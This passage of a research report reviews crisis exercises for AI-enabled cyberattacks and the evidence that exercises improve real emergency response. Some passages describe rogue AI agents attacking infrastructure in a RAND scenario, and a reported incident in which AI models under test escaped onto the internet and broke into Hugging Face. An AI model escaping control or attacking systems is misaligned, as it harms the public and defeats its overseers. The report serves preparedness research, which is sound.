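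These incidents are correlated because criminals who may be unconnected are all using the same tool. The same questions dominated the discussion in all three countries, starting with whether this was a crisis at all. The players had no agreed threshold for when a growing number of attacks becomes a national emergency, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They wanted the government to set such thresholds in advance.

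That would help, but thresholds are harder to write for many small incidents than for one large one. If the threshold for a crisis is an attack that closes a hospital, 300 thefts from small firms would not meet it, even if one model had helped with all of them. A threshold based on the number of attacks works only if somebody collects the reports in one place. People can also disagree about severity when they have an agreed scale, as the 2024 Cyber Storm exercise showed.

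The national investment in FlowGPT caused a second difficulty. To act against the developer, the cabinet had to admit that the government had backed the wrong company and accept the political and economic damage. It also had no independent way to evaluate the model, so it depended on what the developer chose to disclose. The players suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage for more information. This could work if the contract requires disclosure before any crisis, but during a crisis the same funding gives ministers a reason not to scrutinize the developer too closely.

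Participants differed more over what to do. Proposals for protecting essential services ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on important systems to find their weak points. Restricting access is quicker, but it became nearly useless in the second turn because criminals could switch to the downloadable model. Simulated attacks remain useful whichever model the criminals choose. National agencies had never assessed how exposed their systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide which to protect first.

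The players also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing makes sense if the same criminals are attacking everyone, but it also reveals what the defenders know, and a hostile government could use details of an unrepaired weakness. The players agreed more about public warnings, preferring specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations to broad warnings or silence. However, the exercise did not include the public, so it could not test whether people would misunderstand or ignore the advice.

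Agreement among officials from three countries is some evidence, but it is partly a result of the exercise's design, since any group given a scenario with a state-funded developer will probably discuss conflicts of interest. The missing assessments are better evidence because the officials were describing their own agencies, and the organisers could not have scripted those descriptions.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

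The European scenario centred on FlowGPT, so the players could discuss the common cause from the beginning. "Robot Insurgency", an American scenario in the same style, hid the cause at first. RAND began running it in the spring of 2025, and Smith and colleagues report on four sessions. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody could say who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attacks and were spreading.

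The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country and ask for its help in the same week, so acting on a wrong guess would be hard to reverse.

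The players therefore looked for "no-regret" actions that made sense whoever was behind the attack, much as the FAA's pause on new routers did in November 2026. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre could be a mistake, though, because the government would cause another incident if hospitals ran their records on it.

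Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. They doubted that the country could switch off all its vulnerable systems, and asked which were the riskiest and who could shut those down. Answering these questions would require an inventory of the systems and a way to work with their owners at short notice.

Of the 50 seats across the four sessions, 17 went to current or former government officials and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in one session were junior analysts, while all the players in another were current or former officials. The dilemma over China came up in every session, so it does not seem to depend on who was playing. The lists of desired capabilities are weaker evidence, because players give up nothing by asking for better analysis. In another *Infinite Potential*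 report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a biological scenario in which players again wanted monitoring, early warning and more intelligence.

The second briefing in RAND's scenario told the players the cause, so they never had to find it. In the 2006 Cyber Storm exercise, the organisers scattered the evidence among the participants. RAND's scenario tests whether leaders can decide before they know the cause, but not how long the water companies, carmakers and AI developers holding the evidence would take to put it together.

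A smaller loss of control has since happened in real life. According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models being tested for hacking ability had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Responding to the Unknown*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes an earlier exercise covering the first hours of a similar crisis. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference. The company's own records would be the quickest way to find out what had happened, which is a good reason for AI companies to play themselves in such exercises.

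### Four weeks of attacks in Malaysia

In September 2025, the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, ran an exercise that combined different kinds of incident. With support from the US embassy, it brought together policymakers, security agencies, regulators and businesses to respond to a fictional four-week campaign in a politically sensitive period. The campaign began with disinformation, moved on to cyberattacks with physical effects and ended in a national crisis. At each phase, the players advised ministers and agencies on urgent measures.

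ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026) reports that most players stayed within their own agency's job, although the facilitators had told them at the start that they could work together. It suggests several explanations, including that players may have been keeping to their assigned roles, or that the agencies may have no working relationships or shared procedures. The exercise doesn't show whether the problem was in the game or in the government. A facilitator could have learned more by asking each player whom they would phone and whether they had the number.

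ISIS Malaysia also judged that agencies normally take days or weeks to coordinate, while the attacks in the scenario could spread within hours. Better communication alone might not close this gap, because agencies need shared systems and procedures too. Players were unsure what should happen after an investigation, including whether its results had to go through the Attorney General's office before anyone named a culprit.

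Some players decided in the first phase to find out who was behind the attacks, but they dropped their inquiries when the next situation report contained nothing about them. This matters for any exercise about correlated incidents, because looking for a common cause takes people away from helping victims, and players will stop doing it if the organisers never reward the effort. ISIS Malaysia blamed a shortage of time for the inflexible situation reports and recommended a full day for future exercises.

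### An AI opponent for members of Congress

An AI system can make a scenario react by playing the enemy, as in a game CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two House of Representatives committees. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names three Republicans and two Democrats among the players. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces surrounding Taiwan in what Beijing called an exercise. American analysts suspected that Chinese hackers were attacking ports, railways and airports. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that members could speak freely.

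Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side had a limited number of tokens to place on ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime tracking, freight rail, airports, and roads. The others were stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software, and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

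In the first move, the American team spread its defences and the agent, Red Kraken, concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second, the Americans guarded the main transport hubs, and Red Kraken also attacked the commercial software and IT firms that connect shippers with ports. In the third, it attacked undefended AI software that schedules cargo, corrupting the data that people used to make decisions. This may be harder for a port manager to notice than a stopped crane, because a schedule built on false data may look normal for days.

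CSIS concluded that each defensive choice showed the attacker where to go next, but the rules make this likely whoever plays. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 30 tokens to spread over ten targets, the attacker can see where the defender has put its tokens, and winning a target takes three more tokens than the defender placed there. Winning all ten would take 30 + 10 × 3 = 60 tokens. The five least defended would take at most half of that, or 30, so the attacker can win at least five however the defender spreads its tokens. The more informative result is that the members left commercial services and AI software exposed.

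The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes the game as examining how attacks on railways, ports and utilities could cascade. CSIS used the game to argue for laws that would fund state and local cyber defence, though the game did not test any of them. One bill it favours would restore the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helped a state spot the campaign in the 2006 Cyber Storm exercise. CSIS also recommends that Congress run more games with AI opponents and work on them with think tanks like CSIS, a recommendation in which it has an obvious interest.

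### What AI companies have rehearsed

AI companies have joined some government exercises, but not always to practise responding to a crisis. On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to the Pentagon for half a day. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could help (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). The aim was to speed up the Army's adoption of AI agents for cyber defence.

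The executives attended as suppliers, and companies that sell such tools were unlikely to tell the Army it needed fewer of them. Even so, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the Army's cyber forces, left with 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product. The exercise also looked at policies that slow adoption, and the Army planned to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Nobody appears to have asked what OpenAI or Google would do if the attacker were using their own models.

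*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also planning in private for what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected something major within six to 12 months. Anthropic declined to comment, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable.

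Despite the name, this planning has little to do with RAND's method. According to Curi, it concentrates on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. That prepares the companies for the political reaction, but it would not help a water utility that needs to know within the hour whether a company's model is attacking it. OpenAI's own exercises may cover such questions, but the company has not said which scenarios it uses or whether outsiders take part.

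### What the exercises leave out

| Exercise | More than one incident? | Hidden common cause? | AI companies played? | Real channels used? | Public report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 (two) | One in the first; second not described | Not described | Yes | No | Playbook and first scenario |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Yes | Yes, until the second turn | No | No | Yes |
| ISIS Malaysia, 2025 | Yes | Not described | None named | No | Yes |
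| US Army, April 2026 | Continuous attacks | No, one known adversary | Yes | No | Press release |
| RAND Europe, 2026 (three) | Yes | No, the model was known | No | No | Yes |
| CSIS and Congress, July 2026 | Yes | No, China was the suspect | No | No | Organiser's article |
| OpenAI's internal exercises | Not public | Not public | Yes | Not public | No |

Every exercise with a public account was a tabletop, so none could test whether an AI company's emergency contact answers at night or how many governments its staff could advise at once. No AI company took part in RAND's or Malaysia's exercises, the two sets that hid the cause from participants or included several kinds of incident, so no company could supply its records.

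Most of the scenarios treat AI as a weapon or a runaway attacker. None of the public accounts describes a bad update to a model that many hospitals share, or computers crashing after rushed security fixes, the explanation that circulated after the November failures. None mentions unrelated incidents mixed in with the connected ones, which is also true of the Cyber Storm exercises. Only the CSIS game includes a shortage of responders, and its players can move a token from railways to ports far more easily than a government could move an engineer.

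Curi's article mentions a recent case in which, according to CrowdStrike, a hacker used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Each developer could have seen only part of the crime. In CISA's exercises, American companies discussed sharing information with one another, but no exercise in the table required competitors in two rival countries to compare what they knew while thefts were still going on.

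## Do people who have taken part in exercises respond better in real emergencies?

People who have taken part in exercises probably do respond better, at least when the emergency comes soon after the exercise and resembles it, but nobody has measured the benefit well. Most researchers ask participants how confident or knowledgeable they feel. A few score participants in a later exercise, and very few compare what people did in a real disaster. Nearly all of this research concerns hospitals, public health and natural disasters. None of the studies below followed people from a cyber exercise into a real cyberattack.

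Researchers often judge exercises with a model that Donald Kirkpatrick developed for training courses. Its four levels are whether participants liked the training, whether they learned from it, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organisation got better results. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A duty officer may enjoy an exercise, learn the alert procedure and follow it during a real attack, yet still send the alert too late to help anyone.

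### Confidence and knowledge

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers, about three-quarters of them American. Participants generally knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent afterwards, and their organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies looked at effects on daily work or on a real emergency, so it was unclear from the review whether the gains lasted.

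Full-scale exercises seem to bring similar gains. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, assessed 31 studies published since 2000 and also found better communication and less stress. Participants learned more when the scenario was realistic, they had prepared, and the debrief returned to the exercise's aims. They also needed enough time to review and correct their actions. Organisers who want to rehearse many incidents may struggle to leave that time, because the obvious way to create pressure is to keep adding events until the last hour.

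One of the more careful measurements comes from Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany, where about 140 staff treated casualties from a simulated explosion in November 2023. In *Impact of a full-scale mass casualty exercise on hospital staff*, von der Forst, Germann and colleagues (2025) surveyed the hospital's staff before and after the exercise. They ran the first survey before staff knew that an exercise was coming. The two surveys produced 669 usable responses in total, which the researchers converted into scores from 0 to 1.

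Among people who had never taken part in any exercise, familiarity with the hospital's emergency plan rose from 0.36 to 0.49 between the surveys. Their knowledge of practical tasks, such as where to find materials and how to document patients, hardly changed. People who had taken part in the 2023 exercise averaged between 0.79 and 1.00 on the study's four scales. News of an exercise may therefore make a whole hospital more aware of its plan, while only participants learn what they would have to do.

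The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare the same person's answers before and after, and the players may have known more to begin with. The researchers say they cannot conclusively attribute the improvement to the exercise. Staff also rated their own knowledge, and someone who says they know where to report in a disaster may still go to the wrong entrance.

Many other studies are harder to judge because they leave out basic information. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies relevant to public health agencies. Only six gave enough detail to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria. Ten described a single exercise, and the people who designed an exercise often also drew the lessons from it.

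### Cheaper simulations

A full-scale hospital exercise can cost between €10,000 and €100,000, according to von der Forst and colleagues, so it matters whether a cheaper format teaches as much. In the Emergo Train System, health workers move paper casualties and magnetic symbols around whiteboards in real time. British hospitals could use it to meet their legal duty to hold live exercises, but it has not counted since 2016.

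In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) compared Emergo, a whiteboard exercise, with live exercises by reviewing 36 studies, six of which covered Emergo or something similar. They concluded that the two formats offered similar learning. In one study, players made almost the same surgical decisions as the doctors in the real emergency on which the exercise was based.

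But none of the six Emergo studies reported results on teamwork or on command, control and coordination, the skills that simultaneous incidents strain most. Ratwatte and colleagues did not assess the quality of the 36 studies they reviewed, five of which did not report how they evaluated the exercise. The review's claim that lessons from Emergo carry over to real emergencies is based on a single study, apparently the research on the Manchester Arena bombing described below.

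### Performance in a later exercise

In *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) put hospitals across one American state through a tabletop exercise about hazardous materials and scored their performance, which avoids relying on participants' opinions of themselves. Hospitals that had done at least three exercises in the previous three years scored highest, and their lead over the rest was statistically significant. Hospital size, teaching status, staff training and staff's years of experience made no significant difference, so none of these easily explains the result.

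A hospital with a determined emergency manager may both exercise more and perform better, whether or not the exercises help. The researchers also measured performance in a tabletop exercise, so they showed only that hospitals that exercise more do better in exercises. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with the format, since experienced players learn that every inject matters and that evaluators like to hear them offer to notify the state. Agboola and colleagues conclude only that more frequent exercises "may" improve the overall response.

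The study that comes closest to concurrent cyber incidents is *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026). It covers 76 learners, nearly all students, in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. In each exercise, a team had about 90 minutes to handle several incidents at once. Software recorded every action and the emails that teams exchanged with simulated colleagues and officials.

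The researchers used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. For each task, they compared the level it required with the highest level in the team's emails. If a task required a judgement, such as whether to inform the national cyber agency, and the emails only confirmed facts, the researchers recorded a large mismatch. Each step of mismatch multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65, so one step would lower a 75% chance of success to about 66%.

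This is a weak predictor. The mismatch and the level of thinking together explained about 4% of the variation in success. A missing email also counted as the largest mismatch, although many tasks without emails, such as blocking an internet address, did not require any. A second model used the full text of the emails and the log of each team's actions. Given one completed task and one missed task, it would rate the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80% of the time.

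These results could help an instructor notice during an exercise that a team is struggling. They don't show that the learners learned anything from the exercise, because the researchers did not test them outside it. The study shows that software can record coordination in detail, so researchers could compare how a team coordinates in an exercise with how it later handles a real incident.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

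On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health organisations in the area had held two one-day exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 simulated casualties from two simultaneous incidents. Exercise Socrates used the Emergo system to simulate, in real time, a suicide bombing and a gun attack at Manchester airport, with 187 casualties.

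Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health workers who had responded to the bombing or to that year's attacks in London. Of the 86 who answered, 79 had worked on the Manchester response. The researchers compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not. In the table, higher ratings are better, and the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

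| What responders reported | Exercised (36) | Did not (50) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.793 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
| Their organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |

People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but they did not rate their performance significantly higher. The difference in how well trained they felt was the only significant one among 18 such comparisons. About one in 18 would be expected to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, but this difference had a p-value of 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

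The exercises may not have improved performance, but an improvement would also have been hard to detect in this comparison. Of the people in the second group who answered the question, 46% had practised their organisation's emergency plan in the previous three years, so many were not beginners. They also worked alongside colleagues who had just rehearsed. One consultant recalled others saying they were glad to have somebody there who knew what to do.

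The study's interviews with 21 responders suggest that the largest benefit of Socrates reached all responders, whether or not they had taken part. Planners had been developing a scheme that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. It was unfinished when the bomb went off, but managers decided to use it, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone each hospital to ask for space. One interviewee said the managers would not have used it without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. A survey that compares responders who took part with those who didn't can't detect this benefit, because both groups received patients under the same plan.

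Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This suggests that exercises in which people do their jobs help more than those in which they talk. But the two groups overlap, since eight people attended both. Most respondents also did hands-on work on the night, so a tabletop designed mainly for commanders may have suited them less.

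Skryabina and colleagues recorded what responders believed and did not compare patients' survival or the speed of treatment, so they are too generous in calling their results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Several responders were sure that changes prompted by the exercises had saved lives, and one had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries. They may be right, but nobody can know how that night would have gone without the exercises. Three of the five researchers had worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, although not on the teams that delivered them.

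### Who fled the tsunami

The strongest evidence that drills change behaviour comes from the tsunami in Japan on 11 March 2011. Researchers could ask thousands of people whether they had fled, which is a clearer outcome than whether they felt well prepared.

Nakamura, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior*, surveyed adults in the town of Shichigahama whose houses had been seriously damaged. Of the 2,314 who had been in town during the earthquake, 67% evacuated. After adjustment for other differences between residents, the odds of evacuating were about twice as high for people who had taken part in a tsunami drill (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.61). For example, if 60% of people without drill experience had evacuated, twice the odds would mean that about 75% of those with it did.

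*Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues, 2023) analysed a government survey of 10,384 survivors in 41 cities. People who had prepared were more likely to evacuate, and hearing the tsunami warning was the only factor that mattered more. But "prepared" included knowing the evacuation route and the location of a shelter as well as attending drills, so the result does not isolate the effect of drills.

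As Schmöcker and colleagues point out, nobody could survey the people who died. The surveys therefore make evacuation look more common than it was, but this does not necessarily distort the comparison between people with and without drill experience. If half of those who stayed behind died, whether or not they had attended drills, the odds of having fled would double among the survivors of both groups, and the ratio of the two groups' odds would stay the same. The surveys would exaggerate the benefit of drills only if drill participants who stayed were more likely to die than others who stayed, perhaps because they were helping neighbours.

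Not every study agrees. *People's Response to Potential Natural Hazard-Triggered Technological Threats after a Sudden-Onset Earthquake* reports a survey taken after an earthquake in Indonesia, in which 32.8% of respondents had taken part in a drill or some other activity about disaster risk. Taking part had no statistical relationship with evacuating immediately. Grouping drills with other activities may have hidden an effect, or Indonesian drills may have been less useful than Japanese ones.

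Running uphill is also a simple action that one person can take without permission. The tsunami studies are good evidence that practice helps people act quickly on a decision they have already rehearsed, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps twenty organisations agree on who gets the last response team.

### Why nobody can be sure that exercises cause the improvement

Researchers have rarely decided who takes part in an exercise, so the comparisons may reflect who chose to attend. Organisations with money, good plans and interested managers are likely to exercise more and would probably respond better anyway. Some of these studies adjust for size or experience, but this removes only the differences the researchers measured.

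Memory can also exaggerate the effect. The surveys in Manchester and Japan relied on what people remembered, after the disaster, about earlier exercises. A resident who fled may clearly remember the drill that taught them to, while one who stayed may have forgotten attending it. A nurse who coped well may credit a recent exercise for skill that came from twenty years of experience.

Serious emergencies are too rare for researchers to test exercises the way doctors test medicines. To find out whether exercises raise the share of organisations that respond well to a major attack from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 attacked organisations that had exercised and 170 that had not, by the usual statistical standards. If 2% of organisations suffered such an attack each year, a study that followed 200 organisations would take about 85 years.

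Finally, organisers have little reason to write up an exercise that changed nothing, and Ratwatte and colleagues could not rule out that such results are missing from their review. Such gaps, like selective memory and the advantages well-run organisations already have, would mostly make exercises look better than they are. Because emergencies are rare, studies are also too small to settle the question either way. In Manchester, the mixing of exercised and unexercised staff hid some of any benefit from the exercise.

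Correlated incidents could make this question easier to study. The tsunami studies had large samples because one event struck thousands of people at once, and a flaw in a widely used program could likewise affect many organisations at once. If it led to attacks on 500 companies in a week, researchers could compare companies that had recently taken part in an exercise with those that had not. They would need a list of participants made before the attacks, so that nobody had to rely on memory, and the organisers of GridEx and Cyber Storm presumably have one. Organisers with more applicants than places could also choose participants by lottery, which would remove the selection problem.

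### From hospitals to cyber and AI incidents

Hospital staff seldom deal with mass casualties, so Skryabina and colleagues suggest that they may benefit from exercises as volunteers do, rather than as police officers or firefighters do. A security company investigator who handles break-ins every week is more like a firefighter and may gain less from practising the basic work. A company lawyer, a health minister or an AI company engineer who has never briefed a government is in much the same position as hospital staff, so the findings probably apply better to them.

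The Manchester casualty plan may be the most useful thing to copy. Before the bombing, exercises had made planners confident that hospitals could manage their allotted patients for the first two hours. Incident response firms could agree on how many victims each would take in the first days of a large attack, then rehearse with those numbers. Their agreement would be harder to keep than the hospitals' because a firm may not know how long one investigation will occupy a team, whereas a hospital can count its operating theatres.

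Hospitals provide much less evidence on whether exercises help people find the common cause of several incidents. Nobody in Manchester had to work out whether the patients' injuries were connected. Responders to a series of cyberattacks or AI failures may have to spend weeks working out whether the incidents are connected, and none of the studies of real emergencies measured whether practice made people faster at this.

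Practice with the wrong scenario might even do harm. Before 2020, many countries had rehearsed for pandemics, mostly influenza. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, suggests that this may have shaped officials' expectations and left them less prepared for a different virus. This hypothesis comes from early research, but AI exercises face the same risk. Officials who have only rehearsed a hostile state or a runaway model may be slow to suspect that a faulty update caused an incident.

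The time between practice and emergency also differs. Manchester's responders had held an exercise two months before, and several said it was still fresh. One was unsure whether they would have done as well after six months. Cyber Storm and GridEx each take place about every two years, so an attack at a random time would come, on average, about a year after the last exercise. England's health service requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise every three years. No study has established the best interval, and practice against AI tools may go out of date sooner than surgical practice.

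## Why do lessons from exercises go unused?

An exercise can improve a later response even after its participants have forgotten it, if someone used its findings to change a plan, a law or a stockpile. Often this doesn't happen, sometimes because nobody wrote the lesson down and sometimes because nobody had the job or the money to act on it. In other cases officials did act, but the real emergency differed from the one they had prepared for, or the people who had learned the lesson had left. These problems need different remedies. A department without enough staff needs more than a clearer report, and adding staff won't help if they prepare for the wrong emergency.

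### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic. The scenario started in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Players worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

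The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Players also relied on memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of opening the plans. The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons but did little to assign them. In the preface to *Annex B* (2017), the official account of the exercise, Public Health England suggested only that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons and assess whether to do more. The preface is dated nine months after the exercise.

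By then, ministers had set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, gives its history. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, warned that the programme lacked resources. The board was due to finish in early 2018, but in April 2018 ministers set out another 12 months of work. Officials then moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The committee of ministers that had asked for the board did not meet after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the existence of this structure had left him "reassured that essentially everything was in hand".

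Yellowhammer is only a partial excuse, because the Inquiry judged that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Officials had also dropped some of the most useful ideas before the work began. In February 2017 ministers agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Two months later, officials left all three out of the board's work plan.

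### What counted as finished

In June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, officials counted eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, according to a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released. The health department (DHSC) wrote in *Annex A* (2020), a public statement updated that November, that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Both accounts can be true, since officials can take an action forward for years without finishing it.

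The label "complete" sometimes overstated how much officials had done in response to a lesson. One lesson called for arrangements to expand health services in a severe pandemic. Officials marked it complete after the health service produced two internal briefing papers, although it was still writing the guidance for staff. Another lesson, on staff absence, led to a checklist for businesses, but officials paused work on sharing it. A third recommended regular meetings of the UK's four health ministers during a pandemic, and officials marked it complete partly because Covid-19 had already made the ministers meet.

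Some lessons had too many owners. Seven departments and units shared the lesson on managing large numbers of deaths, and the work was still unfinished when the pandemic began. In November 2019 the readiness board heard that capacity in some areas was probably well below what planners had assumed.

### The emergency that came instead

Finishing the work would have only partly helped. The organisers of Exercise Cygnus chose a virus that had already spread widely, so players could not practise stopping it. The planners assumed that Britons abroad would come home only for medical care, and "repatriation" in the exercise meant bringing back the dead. No British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. But the unfinished work on care homes and hospital capacity would have helped against any widespread disease.

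Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, more closely resembled the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials discussed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was responsible for allocating the actions but never did. Officials carried out some of them in part, but had not finished the South Korean briefing or the planning for quarantine. England's Local Government Association did not learn of the exercise until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

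Exercise Alice simulated only 50 confirmed cases, so completing the actions it recommended would not have been enough to prepare the UK for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country would have been "far better prepared" if officials had acted on past exercises and ministers had overseen the work. That is plausible but untestable. South Korea had also learned from a real outbreak, which probably persuades finance ministries more than an exercise does.

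The Inquiry also blames frequent staff changes for the loss of knowledge. For Cygnus, turnover seems to have mattered less than the shortage of people, because some of the most senior officials stayed. Hammond ran the emergency planning unit from August 2016 to August 2020, and the health department had the same top civil servant from before Cygnus until after the pandemic began.

Former ministers argued that Yellowhammer had helped the Covid-19 response, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about supplies of medicines. They had overseen that planning, so they had reason to think well of it, but the government did recruit the staff. Concurrent incidents also make it harder to act on the lessons of an exercise. Since 2009, at least 32 emergencies had made the Cabinet Office shift its priorities. The officials who should be carrying out the lessons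 are often the first people called away to the next emergency, so a run of incidents can halt the follow-up just when it is most needed.

### Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that governments publish the findings within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan that sets out who will do what.

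The UK held its next large exercise, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, players worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. They therefore practised the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. A minister told the House of Lords that each phase involved 6,000 professionals (Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026)).

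The government has published few results so far. DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), issued in March, draws on early findings that are mostly general, such as the need for the four governments to work together and for a broader group of scientific advisers. It replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials were supposed to update after Cygnus more than nine years earlier.

According to the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) web page, the full findings are due in winter 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Under the Inquiry's timetable, they would have been due at the end of January 2026, counting from the last of the three main days, or about the end of November, counting from the recovery phase the government planned for the summer. Waiting for the last phase makes the account more complete, but local councils cannot fix problems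 from autumn 2025 until someone describes them.

In December 2025 an MP asked which minister would be responsible for carrying out the findings. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), referred to the system in which one department leads on each kind of emergency, though Cygnus also had a lead department.

Pegasus rehearsed the response to one disease. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticised the UK's plans because they address single crises and neglect emergencies that happen together or set one another off. An exercise with one emergency, like Pegasus, would not have exposed that weakness.

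### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, FEMA and the state of Louisiana gathered officials from about 50 organisations in Baton Rouge for five days to plan for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and forced more than a million people to leave. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The levees broke in Katrina, whereas water flowed over them in the exercise, but few exercise scenarios have so closely resembled a later disaster. The differences between the scenario and the real storm therefore explain little of what went wrong.

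Planners had recorded the lessons of the Hurricane Pam exercise in a draft plan by January 2005, but they had left some subjects for later workshops. The Senate committee that investigated the response to Katrina reported that FEMA put off follow-up sessions partly because it could not find $15,000 for travel. The House of Representatives' investigation, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), concluded that Pam's lessons were not fully implemented. Lack of money and unfinished work explain this better than staff turnover does, though some participants must have changed jobs in the 13 months between Pam and Katrina.

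Louisiana officials told investigators that they had used some of the exercise's medical and rescue arrangements during Katrina. The plan was more useful where the participants had settled the details themselves than where they had left them for another meeting.

### A response plan that nobody had tested

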